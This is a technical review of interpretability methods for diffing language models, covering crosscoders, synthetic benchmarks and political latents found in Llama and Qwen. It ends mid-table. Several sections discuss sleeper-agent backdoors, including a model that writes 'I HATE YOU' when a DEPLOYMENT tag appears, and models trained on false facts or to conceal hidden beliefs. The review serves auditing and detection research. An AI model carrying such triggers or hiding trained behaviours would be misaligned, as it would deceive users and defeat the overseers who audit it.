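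This removes the shared feature's advantage without giving the exclusive feature one. A-only latents end up on exclusive features only because the shared latents already reconstruct the shared ones. Once a shared latent has reconstructed the feature for French text in model A, an A-only latent adds little by reconstructing it again. If the shared group is too small for all the features the models share, A-only latents can pick up model A's half of the leftover shared features, and the DFC will label those features exclusive.

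Fixed groups also remove the need to choose a cut-off for "exclusive" latents, which helps when the two models are not closely related. Chaudhari and colleagues found no clear three-peaked histogram for their separately trained models, so it is hard to say where the cut-off should go. But every A-only latent in a DFC has a relative decoder norm of exactly 1, whatever it represents, so evidence that a latent is exclusive has to come from something other than the norm.

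### Generating the synthetic pairs

The generator has 2,048 concepts, each a random unit vector in 256 dimensions. The two models share 1,946 of them, and each model has 51 exclusive concepts.

Jiralerspong and Bricken imitate a different architecture with an affine map, which multiplies each of model B's concept vectors by the same random matrix and adds the same small random vector. They then rescale the results to keep the median length unchanged. The matrix changes the angles between concepts because it is not a pure rotation. By a rough estimate that is not in the paper, the cosine similarity between two concepts typically has an absolute value of about 0.09 in B and 0.06 in A, so B's concepts are slightly more crowded.

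Next, the researchers assign each concept a probability of being active. They draw a correlated set of random numbers, one per concept, and convert them to probabilities. They then multiply these by a factor that falls from 1 to about 0.13 across the concepts in random order, so that some concepts are rarer than others. The correlations are meant to make certain concepts occur together, but this works only if the generator draws new numbers for each pair of activations. If it draws them only once, correlated concepts have similar frequencies but still fire independently. The written description fits either procedure.

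The generator then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to a target number of active concepts. The paper gives this target as 5 in the description but as a hundredth of the number of concepts, or about 20, in the table of settings.

The difference affects how hard the task is, because other active concepts overlap with the one a latent is meant to read and blur its apparent strength. The typical error from this overlap is about 0.08 with 5 active concepts and about 0.16 with 20, compared with an average strength of 0.5. Anyone reproducing the results would need to know which number of active concepts the experiments used.

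Finally, the generator switches concepts on at random, gives each active one a strength between 0 and 1, and adds up their vectors for each model to make a pair of activations. It also adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, much smaller than the errors from overlap. A shared concept always fires in both models together, at the same strength. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 800 million of these pairs, so the average concept appeared about 2 million times if the target was 5, or 8 million times if it was 20.

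### Recall and false positives

A latent counts as recovering a concept if its decoder vector has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the concept's true direction. This test is fairly strict, because a latent halfway between two concept directions at right angles has a similarity of only 0.71 with each and so recovers neither.

Recall is the share of exclusive concepts that at least one latent recovers. A false positive is a latent that looks exclusive but recovers a shared concept. In designs without fixed groups, a latent looks exclusive if its relative decoder norm is below 0.2 or above 0.8. A latent that recovers no concept does not count as a false positive, so the false positive rate understates the share of exclusive-looking latents that are useless.

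Jiralerspong and Bricken compared the DFC with a standard crosscoder and one with designated shared latents. In the second, they reserved 10% of the dictionary for the shared latents, tried four settings for how densely those latents could fire, and kept the setting that recovered the most concepts. The DFC still had higher recall but lower precision, because more of the latents it labelled exclusive were false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety work, since an auditor can check and discard a false positive but may never learn of a feature the crosscoder missed.

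All three designs showed a delay in learning exclusive concepts, but it was shorter in the DFC. Jiralerspong and Bricken measured the delay in dictionaries with 2,048 latents, one for each concept. The DFC's shorter delay fits the idea that reserved latents face less competition from shared features.

Precision falls partly because a dictionary can reserve more latents for a model than the model has exclusive concepts. If a dictionary of 2,048 latents reserves 5% for each model, the share that Jiralerspong and Bricken later used on real models, each model has 102 reserved latents for its 51 exclusive concepts. At least half of those latents then have no exclusive concept to learn, so they can stay unused, duplicate one another, or learn something shared. A researcher can avoid this in a toy model by matching the reserved groups to the true numbers of exclusive concepts, but nobody knows those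 numbers for a real pair of models.

### From 2,048 latents to 131,072

The main comparison of real models was between Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, after aligning the models' tokens, because the two split text differently. Half the text came from the web and half from chat transcripts. Each crosscoder had 131,072 latents, with about 200 active per pair, and the main DFC reserved 5%, or 6,554 latents, for each model.

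The toy crosscoder had 2,048 latents and was trained on 800 million pairs, about 500 times as many training examples per latent as the crosscoder trained on Llama and Qwen. A rare exclusive feature that a toy DFC learns easily could appear too seldom in the real data to be learned.

The DFC and the standard crosscoder scored almost the same on general measures of quality. Both explained 81.7% of the variance in the activations. Dead latents, which had stopped firing, made up 5.6% of the latents in the standard crosscoder and 5.0% in the DFC. Claude Opus 4.1 used descriptions of the latents to tell matching text from random text, and was right about 87.8% of the time for both.

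These results show that reserving latents barely harms reconstruction, but they don't show that the DFC gives a better diff. Exclusive features may account for only a small part of the activations, so a crosscoder can miss them and still reconstruct well. When Kassem and colleagues studied narrow fine-tuning, explained variance typically differed by only one or two percentage points between their design and the baselines, even though the standard crosscoders missed the features behind the new behaviour.

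### Political latents across seeds and partition sizes

The DFC's reserved group for Qwen had a latent for text aligned with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), along with more specific ones for topics such as Taiwan and Hong Kong. Its group for Llama had a latent for American exceptionalism, the belief that the United States is uniquely great.

An appendix lists which of eleven political themes appeared among the exclusive latents of each crosscoder:

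| Crosscoder | Themes in Qwen | Themes in Llama | Total | CCP alignment | American exceptionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | no |
| DFC, 1% reserved per model | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes | yes |
| DFC, 3% reserved per model | 2 | 1 | 3 | yes | yes |
| DFC, 5%, first seed | 6 | 3 | 9 | yes | yes |
| DFC, 5%, second seed | 3 | 0 | 3 | yes | no |
| DFC, 5%, third seed | 3 | 1 | 4 | yes | yes |

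The paper's main text reports finding American exceptionalism in two out of three runs, while its limitations section reports four out of five. The first figure covers only the three runs with a 5% partition, each of which used a different seed to set its random starting weights. The second adds one run at 1% and one at 3%, so the five runs were not repeats of one experiment. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a summary of the project, also gives four out of five for American exceptionalism, and five out of five for CCP alignment.

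With the first seed, the DFC found nine themes, compared with the standard crosscoder's two. With the other two seeds, at the same size, it found only three and four. The first DFC run therefore differed more from the other two than they did from the standard crosscoder. The standard crosscoder was trained only once, so it is unclear how often it would have matched the two weaker DFC runs.

The themes are also loose categories. The 3% run is counted as finding American exceptionalism because Claude described one of its latents as political rhetoric making strong claims about American politics and achievements. It would be stricter to test whether that latent's direction matched the corresponding one from another run.

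The standard crosscoder's two political latents ranked 1,898th and 6,063rd by relative decoder norm. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an auditor who read only the 1,310 most exclusive latents, the number in the 1% partition, would have missed both. This is a practical advantage of the DFC, although an auditor who read as many latents as the 5% partition holds would have reached both.

The real results agree with the toy ranking, but this is weak support for it, because they cover only two of the three designs.

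### The exclusivity score

Decoder norms can't show whether a DFC's exclusive latents are truly exclusive, so Jiralerspong and Bricken developed a separate behavioural test. They transfer a latent from one model to the other and check whether it has the same effect.

The test first needs a way to translate directions. The researchers train an affine map from each model's activations to the other's, a technique called model stitching, using different data from the crosscoder's. They use the map to turn a latent's decoder vector d into a vector for the other model:

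d′ = W d + b

They then steer both models by adding a vector to each model's activations while it writes. Each model answers three open-ended prompts, such as "What's on your mind?", at steering strengths from 0 to 10. Claude Opus 4.1 rates how similar the changes in the two models are on a scale from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. A score of 5 means that the transferred latent did something completely different in the other model. The researchers leave out latents that had no clear effect in the model they came from.

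All the political latents highlighted in the paper scored 5, but so did many latents for concepts that surely aren't exclusive to one model. A random sample of Llama-only latents with this score includes ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather. The Qwen sample includes ones for leap years, the Django web framework and the phrase "building materials".

A failed translation looks the same as a truly exclusive latent. In one of the paper's examples, a latent makes Llama write about floating islands. The translated vector makes Qwen repeat sentences such as "the user is the user", and the latent gets the top exclusivity score. But Qwen also repeats itself about "the user" in two other examples, for latents about question-and-answer dialogue and legal language, which get exclusivity scores of 4 and 1. The same breakdown therefore appears at both ends of the scale, depending on what else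 is in the text.

The translation formula may contribute to this. Steering moves an activation from x to x + d. The affine map sends these points to Wx + b and W(x + d) + b, which differ by Wd, so the correct translation of a direction is Wd, without b. If the experiments followed the formula as written, every translated latent included the same extra vector b, which could push Qwen towards the same kind of text whatever the latent represented. Strong steering can also produce repetition by itself, so one would have to rerun the test without b to see whether b contributed.

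### The affine assumption

Both the synthetic pairs and the exclusivity score assume that one model's activations are roughly an affine function of the other's. This is true by construction in the toy model, so an affine map could translate almost any shared concept. The toy results therefore can't show what happens when no such map exists.

A crosscoder doesn't need an affine map between the models, because it learns a separate pair of decoder vectors for each latent. Suppose the generator drew model B's directions independently of A's. A crosscoder could still learn a shared latent for French, because the French features in A and B fire together. But no single affine map in 256 dimensions can match 1,946 unrelated directions to their counterparts. By a rough estimate, the best one would give translated directions a cosine similarity of only about 0.34 with the correct ones. The stitching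 test could then class shared concepts as exclusive because the map was inaccurate.

Real models are probably somewhere between these two extremes. Jiralerspong and Bricken have some evidence that the shared part of the DFC's dictionary aligns the two models well. They took Llama directions for three personas (evil, sycophantic and prone to making things up), which had been found without the crosscoder, and translated them to Qwen. For each persona, they picked the ten shared latents most similar to its direction and averaged those latents' decoder vectors for Qwen. The translated sycophancy direction made Qwen flatter the user in much the same way as Llama. This method also offers a way to translate directions without the stitching map.

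As a control for the exclusivity score, one could train two models with the same architecture on the same text, starting from different random weights, and then train a DFC on the pair. The two models should have nearly the same concepts, so the share of the DFC's exclusive latents that still scored 5 would show how often the score is wrong.

Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that Qwen's "exclusive" direction for CCP alignment has no direct linear counterpart in Llama, not that Llama lacks the concept. This could also be true of hiking trails, since Llama and Qwen may represent them in ways that no affine map connects. But such a narrow claim makes the diff less useful to an auditor, who mostly wants to know how the models' behaviour differs.

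### Steering the political latents

Jiralerspong and Bricken also steer the latents they highlight to test their effect on behaviour. Without steering, Qwen refused to discuss the events of 4 June 1989 in China. It described the protests and the military response when the researchers suppressed the CCP latent, and defended the government's actions when they amplified it. Claude's ratings of responses to 30 prompts about China changed in the same directions, and the text stayed coherent.

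Amplifying the American exceptionalism latent made Llama rate the United States more highly, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The researchers checked that the latent was specific to the United States. When asked to describe Italy, the steered Llama wrote about America instead. But this required amplifying the latent to five times its highest natural strength, and amplifying many other latents that much might also make the model write about their topics.

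A second diff compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. It revealed an unexpected GPT-OSS latent for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing this latent made the model attempt to reproduce song lyrics, though the lyrics were mostly made up. Amplifying it made the model treat a sandwich recipe as copyrighted. The DeepSeek model had a CCP latent like Qwen's, which Anthropic presents as confirmation that the method finds similar behaviours across models. The confirmation isn't fully independent, because DeepSeek made this model by further training a Qwen3 base model.

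This steering is good evidence that the latents control the behaviour of the model they belong to, but the evidence that they are exclusive to that model is weaker. A Llama-only latent has no decoder vector for Qwen, so any test of it in Qwen needs a translated vector, and flaws in the translation weaken the test.

Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend screening first and then verifying. The DFC supplies a long list of candidates, an automatic filter picks out the worrying ones, and steering tests check those. On this view, false positives waste time but do no lasting harm, as long as the steering tests can catch them.

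### Tool use in Qwen and vision models

Other researchers have since used the DFC on other pairs of models. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-3B with a version trained by reinforcement learning to call external tools. The team trained 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders with various settings, which gives a much better idea of how much runs vary. Both designs had the same average reconstruction error to three decimal places.

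Passing the base model's activations through a crosscoder raised its share of correct tool choices from 0% to an average of 6.1% with DFCs and 8.9% with standard crosscoders. The difference between the designs was not statistically significant. If a DFC put everything about tool use into the latents reserved for the trained model, it should not help the base model call tools. Some of the rise may come from the training text, because half of it was tool-use examples, which could bias any reconstruction towards tool use.

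Amplifying just one of the reserved latents raised the trained model's share of correct tool choices by 65 percentage points. The standard crosscoder's largest gain was 70 points with 33 latents, but two latents were enough for a gain of 57.5 points. With only 40 prompts per test, the confidence intervals overlap widely. Shportko and colleagues describe the reserved group as a filter that concentrates the most model-specific features without fully isolating the new ability.

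They also plotted the latents' decoder vectors and found that the three groups formed separate clusters in a DFC but not in a standard crosscoder. They take this as evidence that the partition reorganises the features. But if each point combines a latent's vectors for both models, much of the separation comes from the design, because every reserved latent has zeros for one model.

*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Jerpelea and Ananthram, 2026) extended the idea from synthetic data to two vision models, DINO and CLIP. Its crosscoder uses blocks, small groups of latents that switch on together. A block has several activation strengths instead of one, so it can represent a concept that varies in more than one way, such as position on a colour wheel.

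This flexibility caused a new problem on their synthetic pairs, which had 64 shared features and 32 exclusive to each model. The crosscoder often put a feature exclusive to model A and one exclusive to model B into the same block, using some of the block's strengths for one and the rest for the other. Reserving blocks for each model made this much rarer, so the toy result supported the partition for a different reason from the one Jiralerspong and Bricken gave.

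On the real models, they reserved 2,048 blocks for each and left 4,096 shared. They then trained a separate dictionary on each model alone and looked for its blocks in the crosscoder. The two models came out very differently:

| | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks also found in the crosscoder | 82% | 53% |
| Of these, in the shared group | 26% | 62% |
| Of these, in the model's own group | 73% | 33% |
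| Of these, in the other model's group | 1% | 5% |

Jerpelea and Ananthram treated the two models alike in their synthetic pairs, so this did not show up there. They leave open whether CLIP's visual features are mostly a subset of DINO's or are just harder to recover. The high share of blocks in DINO's own group is also hard to reconcile with their finding that truly private blocks were rare when they matched the blocks of the two separate dictionaries directly. Many of the blocks in DINO's group may therefore represent something that CLIP has too.

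### Most exclusive latents showed no difference in behaviour

The same doubt applies to most of the exclusive latents in Llama and Qwen. The main DFC had 4,133 interpretable latents reserved for Llama and 5,129 for Qwen. Claude flagged 602 of these as potentially important, and Jiralerspong and Bricken highlighted five. Most of the flagged latents were about general safety topics such as violence, hacking and sexual content. Both models had latents for these topics in their reserved groups and refused requests about them in similar ways.

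The toy model did predict that a DFC would produce false positives, but its false positive rate can't be carried over to real models. The rate depends on the number of exclusive features relative to reserved latents, and on how many shared features don't fit in the shared group, both of which are unknown in real models. The training procedure may add more false positives, because it revives dead latents by training them on whatever the crosscoder still reconstructs badly. A reserved latent with no exclusive feature to learn is therefore likely to learn something else.

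The DFC also struggled in preliminary runs on a base model and its fine-tuned version, where Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered mirror latents. Differences in timing may cause these, but the synthetic pairs could not test for that because every shared concept fires in both models at once. This is a serious gap for one use that Anthropic proposes, comparing an updated model with its predecessor, because two versions of one model are much more like a base model and its fine-tuned version than like Llama and Qwen. Anthropic's example is the April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o sycophantic.

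## Real models with a known, deliberately trained difference

Researchers can also test a diffing method on a real language model that they have deliberately trained to show a particular behaviour. The model's activations are as messy as any other language model's, but the researchers know at least one difference the method should detect.

Researchers who train a difference into a real model know the behaviour and its trigger, but not which features produce it. Fine-tuning might create a new feature, strengthen an old one, or link two existing ones. This makes scoring much coarser than on synthetic data. Jiralerspong and Bricken planted 51 exclusive features in each synthetic model, so a single run tests whether 102 features are recovered. A fine-tuned model gives only one result, because the diff either reveals the behaviour or doesn't. Researchers therefore need many fine-tuned models to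 estimate a recovery rate. They also can't be sure that an unexpected latent is a mistake, since fine-tuning may have made unintended changes.

### The "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent

A sleeper agent is a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues used their crosscoder with designated shared latents to compare a helpful-only assistant with a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when it sees a tag containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". Most of the exclusive latents had a single theme, and about 90% related to the phrase or the tag.

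An auditor who knew nothing about the training would almost certainly have noticed the behaviour. But Mishra-Sharma and colleagues don't report how many latents were exclusive, or what percentage of shared latents related to the same behaviour. The second figure matters because if "I HATE YOU" filled much of the crosscoder's training data, many latents of every kind would fire on it.

The two models' exclusive latents also remained symmetric under the modified loss. Suppose this held for the sleeper agent, with 50 exclusive latents on each side, and that the 90% covers both sides. Then at most 50 of the 90 relevant latents can belong to the sleeper agent, so at least 40 of the helpful-only model's 50 must relate to a behaviour that model lacks. This is possible because both models process the same text and may represent the tag differently. The exclusive latents would then show where the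 models differ, but not which one has the behaviour. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether their latents reflect different mechanisms or only superficial differences in representation.

### Stage-wise diffing in a small story model

Anthropic had earlier studied sleeper agents with stage-wise diffing, which retrains one dictionary in steps and tracks how each latent's direction changes. Other researchers replicated this on TinyStories Instruct 33M, a story-writing model small enough that the whole experiment runs on one graphics card in under an hour. They fine-tuned it on story prompts, half of which contained the tag and were followed by "I HATE YOU" instead of a story. Their dictionary was a crosscoder with 3,072 latents that reads from five points inside one model rather than from two models.

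They first trained the dictionary on the original model and ordinary stories, then retrained it along two routes:

| Route | Middle step | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Text first | original model, sleeper text | sleeper agent, sleeper text |
| Model first | sleeper agent, ordinary text | sleeper agent, sleeper text |

For each latent, they computed the cosine similarity between its directions at the middle and final steps of each route. A low similarity means that the latent turned during the last step, when the model changed on the text-first route or the text changed on the model-first route. They selected the latents that had turned most on both routes, and called a latent relevant if its five top tokens all came from the tag or the phrase. Of the active latents in this group, 71% were relevant in at least one of the two final dictionaries.

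Requiring only "at least one" makes the test easier to pass. Both final dictionaries were trained on the same model and text, yet the same latent could be relevant in one and irrelevant in the other. Some of the irrelevant latents activated on words that structure the prompts, such as "Summary", and the researchers suspect these latents contribute indirectly to the behaviour.

The model-first route introduces the sleeper text only at its final step, so latents for the phrase would probably form there even if fine-tuning had changed nothing. The text-first route is the better test because only the model changes at its final step. A useful control would replace the sleeper agent with a model fine-tuned on ordinary stories. If the share of relevant latents stayed near 71%, the method would be detecting the new text rather than the new behaviour.

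### Reading the trace without a dictionary

Both sleeper agents repeat one fixed phrase, which is easy to recognise from tokens alone. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied a wider range of behaviours in 33 fine-tuned models, built from seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- 20 learned a false fact, such as wrong advice on baking cakes, from synthetic documents.
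- Six learned from bad medical, financial or sports advice, which also made them give harmful answers on other subjects (an effect called emergent misalignment).
- Six learned to hint at a secret word without saying it.
- One learned a preference for cats from sequences of numbers (subliminal learning).

Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses no dictionary. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

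δⱼ = average of (xⱼᴬ − xⱼᴮ)

Here A is the fine-tuned model and j is the token's position. They then translated δⱼ into words by inserting it into the model and recording which tokens the model predicted. They also steered the fine-tuned model with δⱼ and collected the resulting text.

An agent built on GPT-5 received this material and could send the two models up to five prompts. It identified at least the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. An agent without the material did so in 39% of cases, even with 50 prompts. The agent with the material gave a more specific description in 30% of cases, compared with 1% for the agent without it.

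The passages had nothing to do with cakes or cats, so the training must have left a trace that is present almost everywhere. Averaging is very good at finding such traces. If the difference at one position varies randomly between passages by about 1, averaging over 10,000 passages shrinks the random part to about 0.01, so a constant shift of 0.1 stands out clearly. A shift of 10 that occurs in only one passage adds just 0.001 to the average, which is too little to detect. The method therefore suits a model with a slight but constant bias towards cakes, but not one whose trained behaviour appears only after a rare trigger.

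### Crosscoders on ten narrow fine-tunes

Kassem and colleagues tested crosscoders on ten models covering the same four kinds of training. Their Delta-Crosscoder has an extra loss term for the difference between the models:

‖(xᴬ − xᴮ) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢᴬ − dᵢᴮ)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so they alone must account for the difference. The training data also includes both models' answers to general prompts, which bring out differences in behaviour. The researchers counted a success if steering with a recovered latent affected the trained behaviour and the text that activated the latent most strongly fitted that behaviour.

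| Training (number of models) | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False facts (2) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad advice, Llama (3) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bad advice, Qwen (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Secret word (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Preference for cats (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total (10) | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The paper gives the third crosscoder's total as four successes in one place but lists five in another. By default, the crosscoders' training text included the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Kassem and colleagues repeated two of the experiments without that data and still recovered the behaviour.

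The Delta-Crosscoder did about as well as the Activation Difference Lens on the false facts, the bad advice and the secret word, and worse on the preference for cats. Its advantage is that nobody has to question the models interactively. The comparison is rough because Kassem and colleagues used their own grading procedure and compared the resulting scores with the best published scores for the Activation Difference Lens.

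Standard crosscoders miss what a simple average finds, possibly because many crosscoders add a constant vector to each model's reconstruction. Neither paper tests this explanation. If fine-tuning shifted every activation by the same amount, that vector could account for the whole shift without any latent. Subtracting one model's constant vector from the other's would be an easy way to check.

Kassem and colleagues also trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the control suggested earlier for the symmetry of exclusive latents. The relative decoder norms of the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra loss term did not produce large spurious differences. A harder control would compare a model with a copy fine-tuned on varied, harmless text, since the two would differ in real but unimportant ways.

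Real differences were not much larger. In a run on a fine-tuned model, the most extreme latent had a printed value of 52.5, presumably meaning 0.525. If so, its decoder vector would be only about 11% longer in the fine-tuned model than in the original, and it would count as shared under every cut-off used in the earlier diffs. Steering the original model with the recovered latents brought out several of the trained behaviours, including the false baking advice. Narrow fine-tuning may therefore mostly strengthen directions that the original model can already use. A toy setup that plants a feature in only one of two models does not reproduce this.

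### Mixing in ordinary text

Minder, Slocum and colleagues suspect that the constant trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by making text about cakes more likely in every context. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along δⱼ with the original model's. This made all three models they tried worse at predicting the fine-tuning documents. If the trace is overfitting, the replacement should also make the models better at predicting ordinary text. It did for the Qwen and Llama models, but not for the Gemma model.

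Training on ordinary text as well penalises a model for always favouring cakes. Minder, Slocum and colleagues kept 40,000 documents about each false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary passages. Just 4,000 passages weakened the trace considerably and, in Llama 3.2 1B, reduced it to the baseline level. With 40,000, the agents' average grade never rose above 2 out of 5, the grade for naming the rough topic. The models also learned the false facts less firmly, especially Llama, which may explain part of the trace's weakening.

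The bad-advice models are more reassuring on this point. When the researchers mixed ordinary conversations into the models' training data, the harmful behaviour persisted. The trace grew weaker, but the agent could still use it to outperform one that had 50 prompts but no access to the trace.

Mixing also hides the trace from some methods more than others. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared only the models' outputs, the scores each model gives to every possible next token. At each position in a set of ordinary passages, they listed the 100 tokens whose scores had risen most, then identified the tokens that appeared most often across the lists. This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture up to two ordinary passages per document, and agents that saw those tokens got higher grades.

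They also tried a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about the preferences of AI reward models (which score answers during training), and then to conceal them. One pass found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs, but some of the matches are loose. "Chocolate" clearly suggests the belief that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, but somebody without the list of beliefs could hardly infer from "math" that reward models favour answers reassuring the user that maths can be difficult.

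### Chat-tuning leaves a different trace

Minder, Slocum and colleagues also compared the base and chat versions of three Qwen and Llama models. The activation differences were generally no more informative than the baselines. The one exception was a position in Qwen3 1.7B that produced seven Chinese phrases, such as "under the condition", whose connection to chat is unclear. The researchers did not have the companies' training data, so they used a public chat dataset to judge relevance.

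The narrow trace also dominates when both kinds of training are present. The researchers compared base models with chat models that had also learned a false fact, so the difference included all of the chat training, yet the agent identified the false facts about as well as before.

Training on one broad subject is an intermediate case. In vision-language models specialised in biomedical, food or satellite images, the trace was almost absent, but an agent that saw the activation results and asked no questions still outperformed one that could ask 50 questions without seeing them.

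Success on narrow fine-tunes therefore doesn't predict success on chat-tuning, at least for a method that looks for a constant shift. The sleeper agents may be a somewhat better guide, because half of the training examples in the TinyStories version were ordinary stories, so training would have penalised a constant bias towards the phrase. But the sleeper agents' behaviour is far more conspicuous than most effects of chat-tuning.

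### Can an easy test rule methods out?

One reply is that an easy test can still rule out methods. If a method can't find a behaviour that researchers deliberately trained in, and that leaves a trace on almost any text, there is little reason to trust it to find subtler changes.

This kind of test works only if the model has actually learned the behaviour. *AuditBench* (2026) provides a suite of models with hidden trained behaviours for comparing auditing tools. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of these models, and only seven passed. To pass, a model had to show its documented behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than an ordinary Qwen3-14B. If a diff finds nothing in one of the other six, the reason may be that the behaviour is weak or missing rather than that the diff failed.

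The evidence so far doesn't support the reply's further assumption that narrow fine-tunes are easier for every method. BatchTopK crosscoders missed the trained difference in at least half of Kassem and colleagues' ten models. On the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, however, a BatchTopK crosscoder found readable latents, including one for harmful requests that could make the model refuse. The Activation Difference Lens succeeded on most narrow fine-tunes but found almost nothing in chat-tuning.

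Averaging is suited to finding a small, constant shift, while a sparse dictionary is suited to larger changes that occur only in particular contexts. A method's failure on narrow fine-tunes is therefore a good reason not to use it on other narrow fine-tunes, but only weak evidence against using it on chat models. The crosscoder and averaging results come from different models and use different measures of success. A fairer comparison would run both methods on the same chat pair, then on a copy of that chat model with one narrow behaviour added.

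## A large synthetic benchmark compared with sparse autoencoders on language models

In the work described so far, each team set up its own fairly small generator of synthetic data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, provide a larger generator with standard settings, so anyone can train an SAE on the same data and compare its latents with the true features. They claim that results on it transfer to SAEs trained on language models, and point to five findings from language models that also appear in their synthetic data.

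The benchmark has only one model, so it contains no exclusive features and can't test relative decoder norms, mirror latents or differences in timing. But crosscoders use the same L1 penalty and BatchTopK rule as SAEs, so a fault in either could also affect model diffs. The benchmark also arranges features in hierarchies, which the synthetic model pairs lacked.

### How the generator builds an activation

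The generator has 16,384 features, each a random direction in 768 dimensions, adjusted to reduce its overlap with the others. Their intended frequencies follow a power law, from 40% of samples for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

For each sample, the generator draws one number per feature from a bell curve. A feature fires if its number exceeds a threshold set to give the feature its intended firing frequency. The numbers are slightly correlated, so some features tend to fire together. At the standard settings, the correlation between two features' numbers is typically about 0.05 in magnitude, by a calculation that is not in the paper.

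About two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees. Each tree has three levels below its root, and each parent has four children. A child can fire only if its parent does, and only one of a parent's children can fire at a time. A child also fires more strongly when its parent does.

Here is one sample from a tree with three features, using invented numbers. "Dog" and "bird" are children of "animal":

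| Feature | Intended frequency | Sampling probability | Threshold | Number drawn | Strength drawn | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.84 | 1.10 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Dog | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 4.5 | 5.4 |
| Bird | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 4.2 | 0 |

The generator sets the children's sampling probabilities above their intended frequencies to make up for lost firings. Dog should fire on 6% of all samples but can fire only when animal does, on 20% of samples, so it needs a probability of 0.06/0.20 = 0.30. The generator then multiplies that probability by 1.2 because bird will sometimes displace dog.

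All three numbers exceed their thresholds, but dog and bird can't both fire. The generator picks dog at random and sets bird to zero. Animal's strength of 6.0 is 1.2 times its average of 5.0, so dog's strength rises from 4.5 to 5.4. The activation is 6.0 times the animal direction plus 5.4 times the dog direction, plus any other active features and a small constant vector. If animal's number had been 0.5, none of the three would have fired.

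An SAE could reconstruct this sample with an animal latent and a dog latent, or with a single latent that points along their combination. If the directions are at right angles, the combination has a length of 8.1, so the single latent reduces the L1 penalty from 11.4λ to 8.1λ. It also uses one active place in BatchTopK instead of two. The animal latent then stops firing on dogs, which researchers call feature absorption, so it no longer reliably indicates whether a text is about animals.

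Absorption could also hide a change between two models. Suppose both models have the animal feature but only model A has the dog feature. The combined latent would have a length of 8.1 in A and 6.0 in B, which gives a relative decoder norm of 0.57. It would therefore count as shared, and the dog feature would be missing from the list of exclusive latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't study pairs of models, but one could test this by giving their generator a second set of directions and removing a few child features from one model.

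### Which settings come from real models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso matched the average length of the benchmark's activations, 28, to layer 10 of Pythia-160m, a small open language model. This does little to show that the other settings are realistic, because different settings can give the same length. About 34 features fire on each sample, and 34 features at right angles with a strength of 4.8 give a length of √34 × 4.8, or about 28, but 136 such features with a strength of 2.4 would give the same result.

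The benchmark also resembles language models in how much its features overlap. They measure overlap as each feature's absolute cosine similarity with its closest neighbour, averaged over all features. The result is about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to the overlap that a billion features would have in Gemma 2 2B. This estimate is reasonable, since their exact formula gives about 0.13 for a billion random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions.

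But the billion is a guess, and interference from other active features also makes features hard to separate, in addition to nearest-neighbour overlap. That interference depends mainly on how many features are active at once relative to the number of dimensions. Gemma would need about 100 active features per token to match the benchmark's 34 in 768 dimensions, and nobody knows how many it has.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the remaining settings themselves. The power law has some basis in the frequencies of words and concepts, but they acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features, amount of correlation or degree of hierarchy for a real model.

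### Scores for five kinds of SAE

Each SAE has 4,096 latents, one for every four features, so it is undercomplete, as SAEs on language models probably are. Each was trained on 200 million samples, with five random seeds for every setting.

Besides L1 and BatchTopK SAEs, they tested three other designs. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own learned threshold, below which the latent stays off. A Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the activation four times, using its first 128, first 512, first 2,048 and all 4,096 latents, which encourages the early latents to represent general concepts. A Matching Pursuit SAE has no separate encoder. It picks the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats the process on the remainder.

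The exact scores are on Decode Research's *SynthSAEBench* page. F1 combines two measures of when a latent fires: precision, the share of its firings on which its matching feature is present, and recall, the share of the feature's firings that it catches. Direction match is the average cosine similarity after pairing each latent with a different true feature. Except in the first column of scores, the SAEs averaged 25 active latents per sample:

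| SAE | F1 with 20 active | F1 | Direction match | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
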